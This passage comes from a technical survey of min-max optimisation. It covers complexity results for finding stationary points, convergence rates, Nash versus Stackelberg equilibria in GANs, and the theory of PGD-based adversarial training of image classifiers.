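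Without the coupled constraint, a payoff that rewards one player for keeping x and y close together rewards the other for moving them apart. Bernasconi and Castiglioni let x and y move apart and encode information in the distance between them.

1. They start with a circuit of logic gates that contains feedback loops. Finding values for its wires that satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. Each wire gets a block of x variables and a block of y variables, and it carries 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close.
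2. When a gate outputs 1, it switches on a term in the payoff that should drive its output wire's blocks apart. Ideally this term would have no stationary point with x = y, but Brouwer's theorem implies that it must have one.
3. They therefore make those points hard to find, by building the term from a PPAD-hard field in the same way as in the 2024 proof.
4. At a stationary point of the whole game, either every wire carries a correct value, which solves the circuit, or some pair of blocks stayed together when it should have separated, which reveals a resting point of the field. Both are solutions to PPAD-hard problems.

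Each wire also feeds other gates, whose terms disturb its blocks. The proof therefore makes n copies of each block and adds a different correction to each. The disturbance grows only like log n, so the corrections can cover a wide enough range for some to nearly cancel it.

PPAD-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if PPAD differs from P. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a bound without this assumption for algorithms that learn about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the number of variables d, even if ε shrinks only like a power of 1/d and computation between queries is unlimited. Second derivatives are unlikely to help much, because d differences between nearby gradients give an approximate Hessian.

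These constructions use complicated functions, but in June two groups independently proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves it for quadratics in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. If the variables were unrestricted, finding a stationary point of a quadratic would only require solving linear equations. When they are restricted to a cube, the difficulty is working out which variables are at 0, which are at 1 and which are in between.

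*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) removes cubic terms by replacing x³ with the highest of many of its tangent lines, and adds variables that select the right tangent. Its main theorem is about two teams whose members share a payoff but choose independently. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players against two, CLS-complete for two against one, and possible in polynomial time for one against one.

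*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) considers games in which each player chooses a single number. Minimising over one number is easy, because each step of bisection locates a stationary point to one more binary digit. With two players the problem is CLS-hard, and any deterministic algorithm that uses only values and gradients needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach accuracy ε. Two more decimal digits of accuracy therefore multiply this lower bound by ten. Grid search still runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, so moderate accuracy is hard to reach only when there are many variables.

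### What the results mean for sequential play

These theorems aren't directly about Stackelberg equilibria, which need not be stationary. Local minimax points are always stationary, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a stationary point of the same game. But the theorems don't show that the hard games have any local minimax points, so they leave open how hard it is to find one in a game that has one.

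Bernasconi and Castiglioni offer their theorem as a fundamental reason why GANs and adversarial training are difficult. That may be right, but the theorem is about the worst case. Its hard games encode logic circuits, and the paper doesn't show that real training objectives resemble those games. Minimising a neural network's loss is NP-hard in the worst case, but gradient descent often does it well.

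Extra assumptions can make stationary points easy to find without making them good solutions. For example, the 1/ε² bound of Dong and colleagues holds if H_yy is invertible wherever the follower's gradient is zero and the search region meets some conditions on its size. Their method adds a penalty to f for how far y is from being stationary and minimises the sum jointly over x and y, so the sum serves as a potential. But in one of their examples, a regression problem in which an attacker alters the labels, (0, 0) is a stationary point with payoff 0, although the best response to x = 0 raises the payoff to 12.5.

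### Minimising φ with a reliable maximiser

A leader with a max-oracle, a subroutine that returns a nearly best reply to any x, can treat the game as minimising φ. φ itself is a potential for this problem. The remaining difficulty is that φ can have corners, where the best response jumps.

If the gradient of f is ℓ-Lipschitz, f never curves downwards in x more sharply than −(ℓ/2)‖x‖² does, so f(x, y) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex in x for every y. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(x) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex too. A function with this property is called ℓ-weakly convex, and it can have a corner like that of |x| but not one like that of −|x|.

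Corners make the gradient a poor measure of progress. For f(x, y) = xy on [−1, 1], φ(x) = |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.001, although the minimum is only a thousandth away. The Moreau envelope smooths out the corner:

φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of [φ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2λ)], with λ < 1/ℓ.

In the example, ℓ = 1. With λ = 1/2, the envelope is x² when |x| is at most 1/2 and |x| − 1/4 beyond that, so its slope at 0.001 is only 0.002. In general, the envelope's gradient at x is (x − x̂)/λ, where x̂ is the x′ that attains the minimum. If this gradient has size g, then x is within λg of x̂, and φ has a subgradient of size at most g at x̂.

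Jin and colleagues use this envelope to measure the progress of a leader who finds a reply within ν of the best before every step of x. Let L bound the gradient of f, and let D be the difference between the envelope's starting value and the minimum of φ. After T steps of size γ/√(T + 1), an iterate x̄ picked at random satisfies

E‖∇φ_λ(x̄)‖² ≤ 2(D + ℓL²γ²)/(γ√(T + 1)) + 4ℓν, with λ = 1/(2ℓ).

The slope of f at the chosen reply can be used as a slope for φ because f(x′, y) never exceeds φ(x′) and nearly equals it at the current x. A small enough step therefore brings x closer to x̂, unless the squared gradient of the envelope is already below 4ℓν. Halving the gradient takes about sixteen times as many steps and requires replies four times as accurate. With ℓ = 1, a gradient of 0.01 requires replies that bring f within 0.000025 of its maximum over y.

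The guarantee assumes that the oracle exists, and for the maximum-cut follower no fast oracle does unless P equals NP.

### Rates when f is concave in y

If f is concave in y and Y is compact and convex, gradient methods can find nearly best replies without a separate oracle. An algorithm can then aim either for a point where the envelope of φ has gradient at most ε, or for a pair (x, y) that satisfies the first-order conditions to within ε. The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows in each case. Zhang, Xu and So compiled these rates in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) and contributed the last two rows in September.

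| Method | Stationary point of φ | First-order stationary pair |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with a fast follower | 1/ε⁶ | not given |
| Smoothed GDA | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Best methods with nested loops | 1/ε³, times logarithms | 1/ε^2.5, times logarithms |
| Moving-centre extragradient | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^2.5 |
| Lower bound | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^2.5 |

At ε = 0.01, these rates imply that GDA needs 10¹² evaluations to find a stationary point of φ and the new method needs 10⁶, ignoring constants. A first-order pair takes about 10⁵, so the target that respects the order of play takes more evaluations to reach. The lower bounds apply to methods that, apart from projections, move only in directions given by earlier gradients.

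The new method adds two penalties to f. One keeps x near a moving centre and makes the payoff strongly convex in x, while the other makes it strongly concave in y. The modified game has a single saddle point, which the method tracks with extragradient steps as the centre moves. Each iteration needs at most three gradient evaluations.

If f is strongly concave in y with condition number κ, reaching either target takes on the order of √κ/ε² evaluations, which is also optimal for the same class of methods. The bound for plain GDA is κ²/ε², which is 1,000 times as large when κ = 100.

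Polynomial rates exist even under coupled constraints when the game is sequential. Lu and Mei (2024), in *A first-order method for nonconvex-strongly-concave constrained minimax optimization*, find a point that approximately satisfies the first-order conditions in about 1/ε^3.5 operations, up to a logarithmic factor, and an earlier method handles merely concave objectives in about 1/ε⁴. The PPAD-hardness results under coupled constraints, which hold even when f is concave in y, concern a different problem, in which each player must obey the constraint while the other's choice stays fixed. In Lu and Mei's problem, the coupled constraint restricts only the follower, and the leader takes into account how x changes the follower's options.

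The hard game (x − y)·F(x) can become easy when the leader moves first. If we ignore the edges of the cube, the follower sets each coordinate of y a distance Δ from the same coordinate of x, in whichever direction raises the payoff. So φ(x) is Δ times the sum of the absolute values of the components of F(x). When F is linear, φ is convex and easy to minimise, even though finding a stationary point of the simultaneous game is PPAD-hard.

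## Generative adversarial networks

People train a GAN to obtain a generator and usually discard the discriminator afterwards, and the minimax problem reflects this. The generator x comes first, and the discriminator y, chosen in reply, measures how far the generator's output is from the real data. In the original GAN, the discriminator gives each image a probability D of being real, and

f(x, y) = E log D(real image) + E log(1 − D(generated image)).

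Let p and q be the probability densities of real and generated images. The best response to a given generator is D = p/(p + q), and substituting it into f gives

φ(x) = 2·JS(p, q) − log 4,

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The generator in a Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore the one whose output is closest to the data. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) uses a different distance. Its payoff is the average of D over real images minus the average of D over generated ones, where D can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. Here φ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. A real discriminator is a network of limited size, so in practice φ only approximates these distances.

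If the discriminator committed first, the generator's best reply would be to produce only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, which would make the generator useless. Metz and colleagues point out that each ordinary generator step, which treats the discriminator as fixed, moves partway towards this collapse.

### GANs with no Nash equilibrium

If the generator can match the data distribution exactly, a Nash equilibrium exists. When the generator does match it, the discriminator cannot do better than giving every image the same score. Every generator has the same loss against that discriminator, so neither player gains by changing its strategy alone.

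Many GANs can't match their data, partly because developers restrict the generator to stabilise training. In *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove that several standard GANs may then have no Nash equilibrium. In their example, the data are normally distributed with a variance above 1, and a linear generator can shift its random input but can't stretch it.

In one dimension, let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator turns a standard normal number z into wz + u, with w between −1 and 1. For the WGAN,

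φ(w, u) = E|(2 − |w|)z − u|,

which is smallest at u = 0 and w = 1 (or −1, which gives the same distribution). The distance there is about 0.80. The generator's output is too narrow, so the best discriminator is D(a) = |a|, which gives high scores to values far from 0.

If this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower its loss by shifting all its output away from 0, where the scores are higher.

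| Shift u | Loss against the fixed discriminator | True distance φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 3.00 |

Every Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, so the only candidate is the pair in the top row. The generator gains by shifting there, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar also cap the size of the shift, which doesn't affect this argument. Without a cap, the most a discriminator that moved first could guarantee itself would be 0, which it could do by giving every value the same score, so the minimax gap would be the full 0.80.

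The preprint *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) gives a more general proof. For any w and u, the best discriminator makes f a concave function of the shift, so the generator can always gain by moving in at least one direction. The same argument applies to the original GAN. With w = 1 and u = 0, its best discriminator assigns a one-third chance of being real to a value of 0 and a 94% chance to a value of 3, so the generator again gains by shifting.

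A Nash equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. Suppose the data have a standard deviation below 1 and the generator can't shrink its input, so w must be at least 1. With w = 1 and u = 0, the output is more spread out than the data, and the best discriminator for the WGAN is D(a) = −|a|, which gives higher scores to values nearer 0. No other allowed choice of w and u brings the output closer to 0 on average, so this generator and discriminator form a Nash equilibrium.

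### Freezing a trained discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar then tested whether trained networks behave like the Gaussian example. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits (MNIST) and celebrity photographs (CelebA). Two were WGANs that limited the discriminator's slope in different ways, and the third was SN-GAN, which limits it by rescaling the network's weights. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for 10,000 more.

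At a local Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. In all six experiments it fell rapidly, and the image quality deteriorated. The table above shows the same pattern, with the loss against a fixed discriminator falling as the generator moves away from the data.

The test is good evidence that these networks were not at a local Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they had reached a Stackelberg equilibrium. The generator could also have lowered its loss if training had not converged, and a discriminator that was not yet a best response could also have given it a misleading training signal.

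### Between Stackelberg and Nash

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose an intermediate concept in which the discriminator can respond to a change in the generator, but incurs a penalty for moving far. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a λ-proximal equilibrium if, for every x and y,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ of [f(x, y′) − λ‖y′ − y\*‖²].

When λ = 0, the response is not penalized and the definition is that of a Stackelberg equilibrium. As λ tends to infinity, the penalty prevents any response and the definition approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. The condition becomes stricter as λ grows, so every equilibrium for one value of λ is also an equilibrium for all smaller values. For the earlier quadratic −3x² + 4xy − y², the right-hand side at the origin is (4/(1 + λ) − 3)x², so the origin is a λ-proximal equilibrium for λ up to 1/3.

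In a GAN, the distance between two discriminators should depend on the scores they give, not on how their weights produce those scores. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore take the gradient of each score with respect to the image and average the squared distance between the two gradients over the real data.

They prove that proximal equilibria exist for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, under certain conditions. One kind measures the distance between distributions by half the squared distance that each point travels. If the set of best discriminators is convex, the generator closest to the data is part of a λ-proximal equilibrium with λ = 1/2. In the Gaussian example with this distance, the closest generator again has w = 1 and u = 0. A shift of u against a fixed discriminator lowers the loss by u²/2. If the discriminator responds optimally, the loss is u²/2 higher than before the shift, and the penalty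 for the response is λu². The generator therefore gains nothing from the shift when λ is at most 1/2, which is consistent with the theorem.

For the ordinary WGAN, the theorem gives a λ-proximal equilibrium if every data point must move at least a distance λ and a convexity condition holds. The Gaussian example doesn't meet the distance condition, because points near 0 hardly move. It has no λ-proximal equilibrium for any positive λ, so not every Wasserstein GAN has one. This is because a small shift u lowers the loss by about 0.4u² against the fixed discriminator, while the penalised response recovers only an amount proportional to u³/λ, which is smaller when u is small.

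Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing test with λ = 0.1. Before each generator step, they started from the frozen discriminator and took 50 steps towards the best penalised response. The SN-GAN's loss changed little and its images kept their quality. The preprint reports similar results for the two WGANs, except that one WGAN's loss on CelebA still fell, by about a third as much as in the original test. These results are consistent with a local proximal equilibrium, but they could also occur if training were incomplete, because a discriminator that can respond tends to stop the generator from drifting. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) later adopted proximal equilibrium as a general description of what GANs converge to.

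The same idea gives a training method, proximal training, in which the discriminator takes 20 steps on the penalised objective before each generator step. Farnia and Ozdaglar evaluated it on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, which uses a separate image classifier and is higher when the images are easy to classify and cover many classes. The size in the table sets the width of the networks' layers.

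| GAN | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN with clipped weights, size 64 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| WGAN with clipped weights, size 128 | 2.52 | 4.23 |
| SN-GAN, size 64 | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| SN-GAN, size 128 | 5.62 | 6.12 |

Proximal training scored higher in every row. The largest gain is over a baseline of 2.52, well below the score of the smaller version of the same network, so ordinary training probably went wrong there. The other gains are between 0.4 and 0.6, with reported uncertainties of about 0.2 on each score. The standard set-up took five discriminator steps for each generator step, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps rather than the penalty. Metz and colleagues also warn that the Inception score measures the quality of individual images reasonably well but not their diversity, which a collapsing generator loses.

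### Curvature at the end of training

Second-order tests check for local Nash and local minimax points more directly than freezing the discriminator does. A point where the generator's loss curves downwards while the discriminator stays fixed fails the local Nash test, but it can still pass the local minimax test, which uses the Schur complement.

*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) found that GANs with excellent performance had converged to stable points where the generator's loss was not at a minimum, since some small changes to the generator would have lowered its loss and others would have raised it. The paper also found strong rotation around these points, as the theory of GDA predicts.

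Fiez and colleagues computed the curvatures for small networks with one or two hidden layers of 32 units, trained to reproduce two-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions. They compared ordinary gradient training with their Stackelberg updates, using ten random starts for each method.

When the centres of the distributions formed a diamond, both methods learned the mixture. The discriminator's curvature and the Schur complement had almost everywhere the signs expected near a strict local minimax point. But the generator's own curvature H_xx was almost zero in nearly every direction, so the points failed the strict test for a Nash equilibrium.

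This result doesn't distinguish the two equilibria as well as it seems to. When the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives everything the same score, the loss doesn't depend on the generator, so H_xx is exactly zero. Farnia and Ozdaglar's result for generators that can match the data shows that such a pair is still a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues themselves suggest that the zeros may reflect a generator that had learned the data.

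With the centres in a circle, ordinary training cycled and did poorly until the step sizes became small, then settled near a Nash equilibrium. The Stackelberg updates converged quickly to a good solution near a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash one. This is better evidence that a good GAN need not be at a Nash equilibrium, although it comes from one small problem. The generator also maximised log D on its own images instead of minimising log(1 − D). This common change gives it larger gradients early in training, but it means the game was not zero-sum, so the results for minimax problems don't fully apply.

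Fiez and colleagues also trained a larger GAN on MNIST with the Stackelberg updates. It produced realistic digits and came close to the maximum Inception score. They ran this experiment mainly to show that the updates are practical for large networks, and it does not show that the updates are better than ordinary training.

### Training the generator to expect a response

Metz and colleagues tested unrolling, the method described earlier in which the generator's gradient accounts for the discriminator's next k steps.

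"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" first tests unrolling on a ring of eight normal distributions. With ordinary training, the generator produced samples from one distribution at a time and kept switching between them. With ten unrolled steps, it soon covered all eight. In a harder test, each image combined three random digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows the average number of combinations the generator learned to produce with each of two discriminator sizes.

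| Unrolled steps | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Unrolling helped the smaller discriminator more. For the larger one, the difference between zero and ten unrolling steps is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain much of it.

Metz and colleagues separated the effect of anticipation from that of extra discriminator training by testing a variant of their method on the ring. The variant updated the generator against a discriminator that had already taken the unrolled steps, but left out the part of the gradient that accounts for how those steps depend on the generator. The full method worked better, so a stronger discriminator doesn't explain all of the gain, at least on this small problem.

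Follow-the-Ridge, which corrects the discriminator's step for the generator's move, also did well on small mixtures. On a mixture with three peaks, GDA and extragradient missed some. Follow-the-Ridge found all three, and its discriminator ended up giving every value the same score. It also recovered the missing peaks when started from the networks GDA had trained. At the end, the discriminator's curvature and the Schur complement had the signs that a local minimax point requires. Consensus optimisation, which penalises large gradients and ignores the order of play, also found all three peaks but had not converged after 50,000 steps.

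Better convergence did not always produce better samples. On a two-dimensional mixture, GDA covered every peak even though its networks never converged. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, the gradients shrank much faster under Follow-the-Ridge than under GDA, but the generated images did not improve as much. In *HessianFR*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2022) speed up Follow-the-Ridge by using more second-derivative information in the discriminator's update, and report better images than the methods they compared it with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

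### Step sizes and the gradient penalty

A larger timescale ratio τ is a cheaper way to make the discriminator respond, because it needs no second derivatives. Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with the generator's initial step size fixed and the discriminator's step 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as large. They ran each setting three times and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better. These are the average results after 300,000 updates:

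| τ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

The improvement from τ = 1 to τ = 4 is much larger than the variation between runs, which makes this the clearest gain on real images among these studies. But the experiment doesn't show that the gain comes from reaching a different kind of equilibrium. The generator's step size was the same at every τ, so the discriminator's step size rose with τ, and a larger step may have helped simply because the discriminator had been learning too slowly.

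The GANs also used a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's score around real images. Fiez and Ratliff prove that, if the generator can match the data and some further conditions hold, this penalty makes the solution locally stable at every learning-rate ratio τ. In that case the Stackelberg equilibrium is stable without a large τ, and increasing τ can only change how fast training converges.

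A very simple GAN shows how the penalty works. All the real data are at 0, the generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator's score for a value a is ya. Near the solution x = y = 0, the payoff behaves like a multiple of xy, so GDA circles the solution, as in the earlier example. The penalty, with strength μ, subtracts μy²/2 from the payoff and makes the solution stable at every τ.

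The best ratio τ depends on the penalty μ. In this simple GAN with μ = 0.3, training converged faster at τ = 8 than at τ = 16, and with μ = 1 any ratio above 1 slowed it down. The image experiments also gave the best results at an intermediate ratio, so Fiez and Ratliff suggest that some findings from the simple game apply to large networks.

Other settings had effects of a similar size. The results in the table use generator weights averaged over many recent steps. With a much shorter average, the CIFAR-10 distance at τ = 1 was 26.1 instead of 22.4. Reducing the penalty from μ = 10 to μ = 1 lowered the distance at τ = 4 from 21.62 to 19.49 after 150,000 updates. All of these images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the best settings may differ for larger images and networks.

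### Adversarial losses in newer systems

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, have since replaced GANs for most image generation. Their basic training objective is an ordinary minimisation with no discriminator. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the closely related score-based models were easier to optimise than GANs, but that drawing high-quality samples from them was hard.

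Adversarial losses are still common as one part of a larger objective. For example, many of the autoencoders that compress images for diffusion models combine an adversarial loss with a reconstruction loss. Some methods for making a diffusion model produce an image in one or a few steps also use a discriminator.

The sequential view still applies to these objectives. If r(x) is the reconstruction error, the problem becomes

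min over x of [r(x) + max over y of f(x, y)].

The discriminator can't affect the extra term r(x), so its best response stays the same, and the game is still a minimax problem in which x is chosen first. But the term can create a Nash equilibrium where there was none. In the Gaussian game with squared distances, a shift of u lowers the generator's loss by u²/2 when the discriminator stays fixed. If the objective includes a penalty cu² on the shift, the loss changes by (c − 1/2)u². When c is at least 1/2, shifting no longer lowers the loss, and the Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

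The order of play may therefore matter less when the adversarial loss is only a small part of the objective. The GAN experiments above don't test this, because their generators had no reconstruction error to minimise.

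## Robust classifiers

The follower in a GAN is a whole network that the program keeps and improves throughout training. In adversarial training, the leader x is a classifier's weights, and the follower is only a set of small changes to the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that most later work uses. For images a₁, …, aₙ with correct labels b₁, …, bₙ, it is

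min over x of (1/n) Σᵢ max over yᵢ in S of ℓ(x, aᵢ + yᵢ, bᵢ).

The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The set S allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Each image has its own perturbation yᵢ, so the follower's problem splits into n separate ones. The budget doesn't depend on the weights, so there are no coupled constraints. Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle point problem, but they don't need a saddle point. They want a classifier with a small worst-case loss φ(x), because a small enough φ guarantees that no permitted perturbation fools it.

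### One training step

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a training step works as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of images and gives each a random perturbation within the budget.
2. With the weights fixed, it takes seven steps up the gradient of the loss. Each step moves every pixel by 2, and the program then brings any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. This routine is known as projected gradient descent (PGD), because going up the loss is the same as going down its negative.
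3. With the perturbations fixed, it takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights.

The program then discards the perturbations and starts from new random ones the next time it draws the same images. GDA instead carries y over from one step to the next.

Seven steps of ascent may not find the best response, since the loss isn't concave in the perturbation. To see how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient methods wouldn't find perturbations with much higher loss, though, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out isolated ones.

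With ordinary training, their larger network correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images, but only 3.5% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. With adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. When they trained the same network against a follower that took a single large step, it reached 95.1% against that follower and 0% against PGD. The leader had learned to resist only a weak attack, and its worst-case accuracy was no better than with ordinary training. Some small networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training could make them accurate on unaltered images.

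A defence tested only against perturbations fixed in advance looks stronger than it is, because a real follower chooses its perturbation after seeing the defence. The network with 45.8% accuracy got 64.2% on perturbations computed for a separately trained copy, but 50.0% on perturbations computed for the network itself with the same number of steps.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

The third step of training holds the perturbations fixed while the weights change, although the follower would answer new weights with new perturbations. Danskin's theorem explains why this can still be correct. Write f for the training loss as a function of both players' choices, and Y\*(x) for the set of best responses to x. If f is differentiable in x with a gradient that is continuous in both variables, and the follower's set is compact, the slope of φ in a direction h is

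φ′(x; h) = max over y in Y\*(x) of h·∇ₓf(x, y).

If the best response y\* is unique, this gives ∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*), the gradient that the training step uses. The follower's readjustment does not appear in this gradient because y\* already maximises f, so adapting y\* to a tiny change in x barely increases f.

Training in practice doesn't quite meet these conditions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero, and PGD finds only approximate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues expect training to hit the kinks too rarely to matter. For a local maximum, they apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which that maximum is global, so the guarantee covers only a follower restricted to that set.

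*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a reply that isn't optimal can give a gradient of zero and stop training. For example, let f(x, y) = xy² with y between −1 and 1. For positive x, the maximum over y is φ(x) = x, which has slope 1. But at y = 0 the slope of f is 0 in both x and y, so training can't move x and gradient ascent can't move y. The random perturbations at the start of each training step make this unlikely.

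### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also drew the corollary that if y is any best response, even one of several, and ∇ₓf(x, y) is nonzero, then a small step against this gradient lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ were smooth, but where best responses tie, φ can have a corner and rise in both directions.

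*Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, uses the earlier function f(x, y) = xy, with y in [−1, 1], as a counterexample. At x = 0 every y is a best response. If the follower picks y = 1, the leader's step takes x to −η, and φ(x) = |x| rises from 0 to η, however small η is.

Here x = 0 was already the best choice, so no step could have helped. With two weights, the step can go wrong even when a better one exists. Let

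f(x, y) = x₁ + 2x₂y, with y in [−1, 1], so φ(x) = x₁ + 2|x₂|.

At (0, 0) every y is again a best response, and y = 1 gives the gradient (1, 2). A step of size η leads to (−η, −2η), where φ is 3η. Lowering x₁ alone would have reduced φ to −η.

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines several perturbations. By Danskin's theorem, the steepest descent direction is the unit vector h that minimizes the largest product h·gᵢ, where the gᵢ are the gradients at the tied perturbations. This is itself a small minimax problem. If the follower may mix the gradients, the payoff is convex-concave, so the order of play doesn't matter. The solution is to step in the direction opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, y = 1 and y = −1 give the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose shortest weighted average is (1, 0). *Extreme Miscalibration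 and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to adapt the method to text.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble unless steps are tiny. If the leader starts at x₂ = 0.01, the best response is unique, yet any step size above about 0.013 still raises φ. Near-ties also seem to be common, since Cevher shows that perturbations optimised from different starts stay well apart but reach similar losses, as in the experiment with 100,000 starts. The similarity of these losses made the follower's problem look tractable, but it is also a reason to doubt the leader's gradient.

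On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and that robustness rose faster early in training. They saw these gains in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network. PGD still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory can't explain this.

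Part of the answer may be that raising φ in one step needn't do lasting harm. In the example with two weights, the first step leads to (−η, −2η), where the best response is y = −1 and the gradient is (1, −2). The second step leads to (−2η, 0), the same point that two DDi steps would have reached. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for a leader with a max-oracle allows for such temporary increases because it requires progress only on average. The counterexample refutes the corollary, but that guarantee still holds, at least for smooth networks with nearly optimal replies.

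Taking large steps with the perturbations held fixed is more dangerous. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may never converge if the leader retrains completely against the current perturbations before the follower replies. This can happen even for a linear classifier in a simple model where a unique Nash equilibrium in single actions exists and is robust. It also happens in the game xy on [−1, 1]. The leader answers y = 1 with x = −1, the follower switches to y = −1, the leader switches to x = 1, and the cycle repeats without approaching x = 0.

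### Should both players use the same loss?

The developer wants to reduce mistakes, but the number of mistakes jumps as the weights change and gives no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy as a surrogate. Robey, Pappas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that cross-entropy is a suitable surrogate for the leader but not for the follower.

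If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct label as 0, cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms is an upper bound on the error. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 when the classifier makes a mistake, because the correct label then has a probability of at most 1/2. The leader can limit the error by lowering this bound, but the follower can raise it without causing any mistakes. Cevher illustrates this with two perturbations of an image that has four possible labels, of which the first is correct.

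| Probabilities of the four labels | Cross-entropy | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.94 | correct |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0, 0 | 1.03 | wrong |

A follower who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and fails to find the misclassification. Robey and colleagues show that the difference in loss can grow without limit as the number of labels increases. With only two labels the problem disappears, because making the correct label less likely is the same as making the wrong one more likely.

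They give the follower a different objective, the margin. For a wrong label j, the margin is the network's score for j minus its score for the correct label, and a positive margin means a mistake. The follower looks for the perturbation and the wrong label that together give the largest margin. Robey and colleagues prove that this perturbation causes a mistake whenever any permitted one does, so the follower can maximise the error itself using gradients. It runs one ascent for each wrong label and keeps the best result. The two-level problem is then

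min over x of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(x, aᵢ + yᵢ\*(x), bᵢ), where yᵢ\*(x) maximises the margin for image i.

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, a Stackelberg game in which the players have different objectives. Danskin's theorem no longer applies, because y\* maximises the margin and not ℓ, so a shift in y\* can change the leader's loss to first order. The training method, BETA-AT, omits this effect by updating the weights with y\* held fixed. The omission is harmless if the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full budget, since a small change in the weights usually doesn't alter such a perturbation.

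According to Robey and colleagues, the zero-sum version loses all guarantees about robustness. That goes too far. For any image,

largest error over y ≤ ℓ at y\* ≤ largest ℓ over y.

The first inequality holds because y\* causes a mistake if any perturbation can, and the loss on a mistake is at least 1. So ordinary adversarial training also minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, provided the follower maximises ℓ, but the two-level problem has a tighter bound. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed show that, with two labels, minimising the worst-case value of some surrogate losses also minimises the worst-case error, and they characterise exactly which losses have this property. Robey and colleagues' argument is most convincing for testing a finished classifier, where a follower who misses mistakes makes the classifier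 look more accurate than it is.

### Results on overfitting

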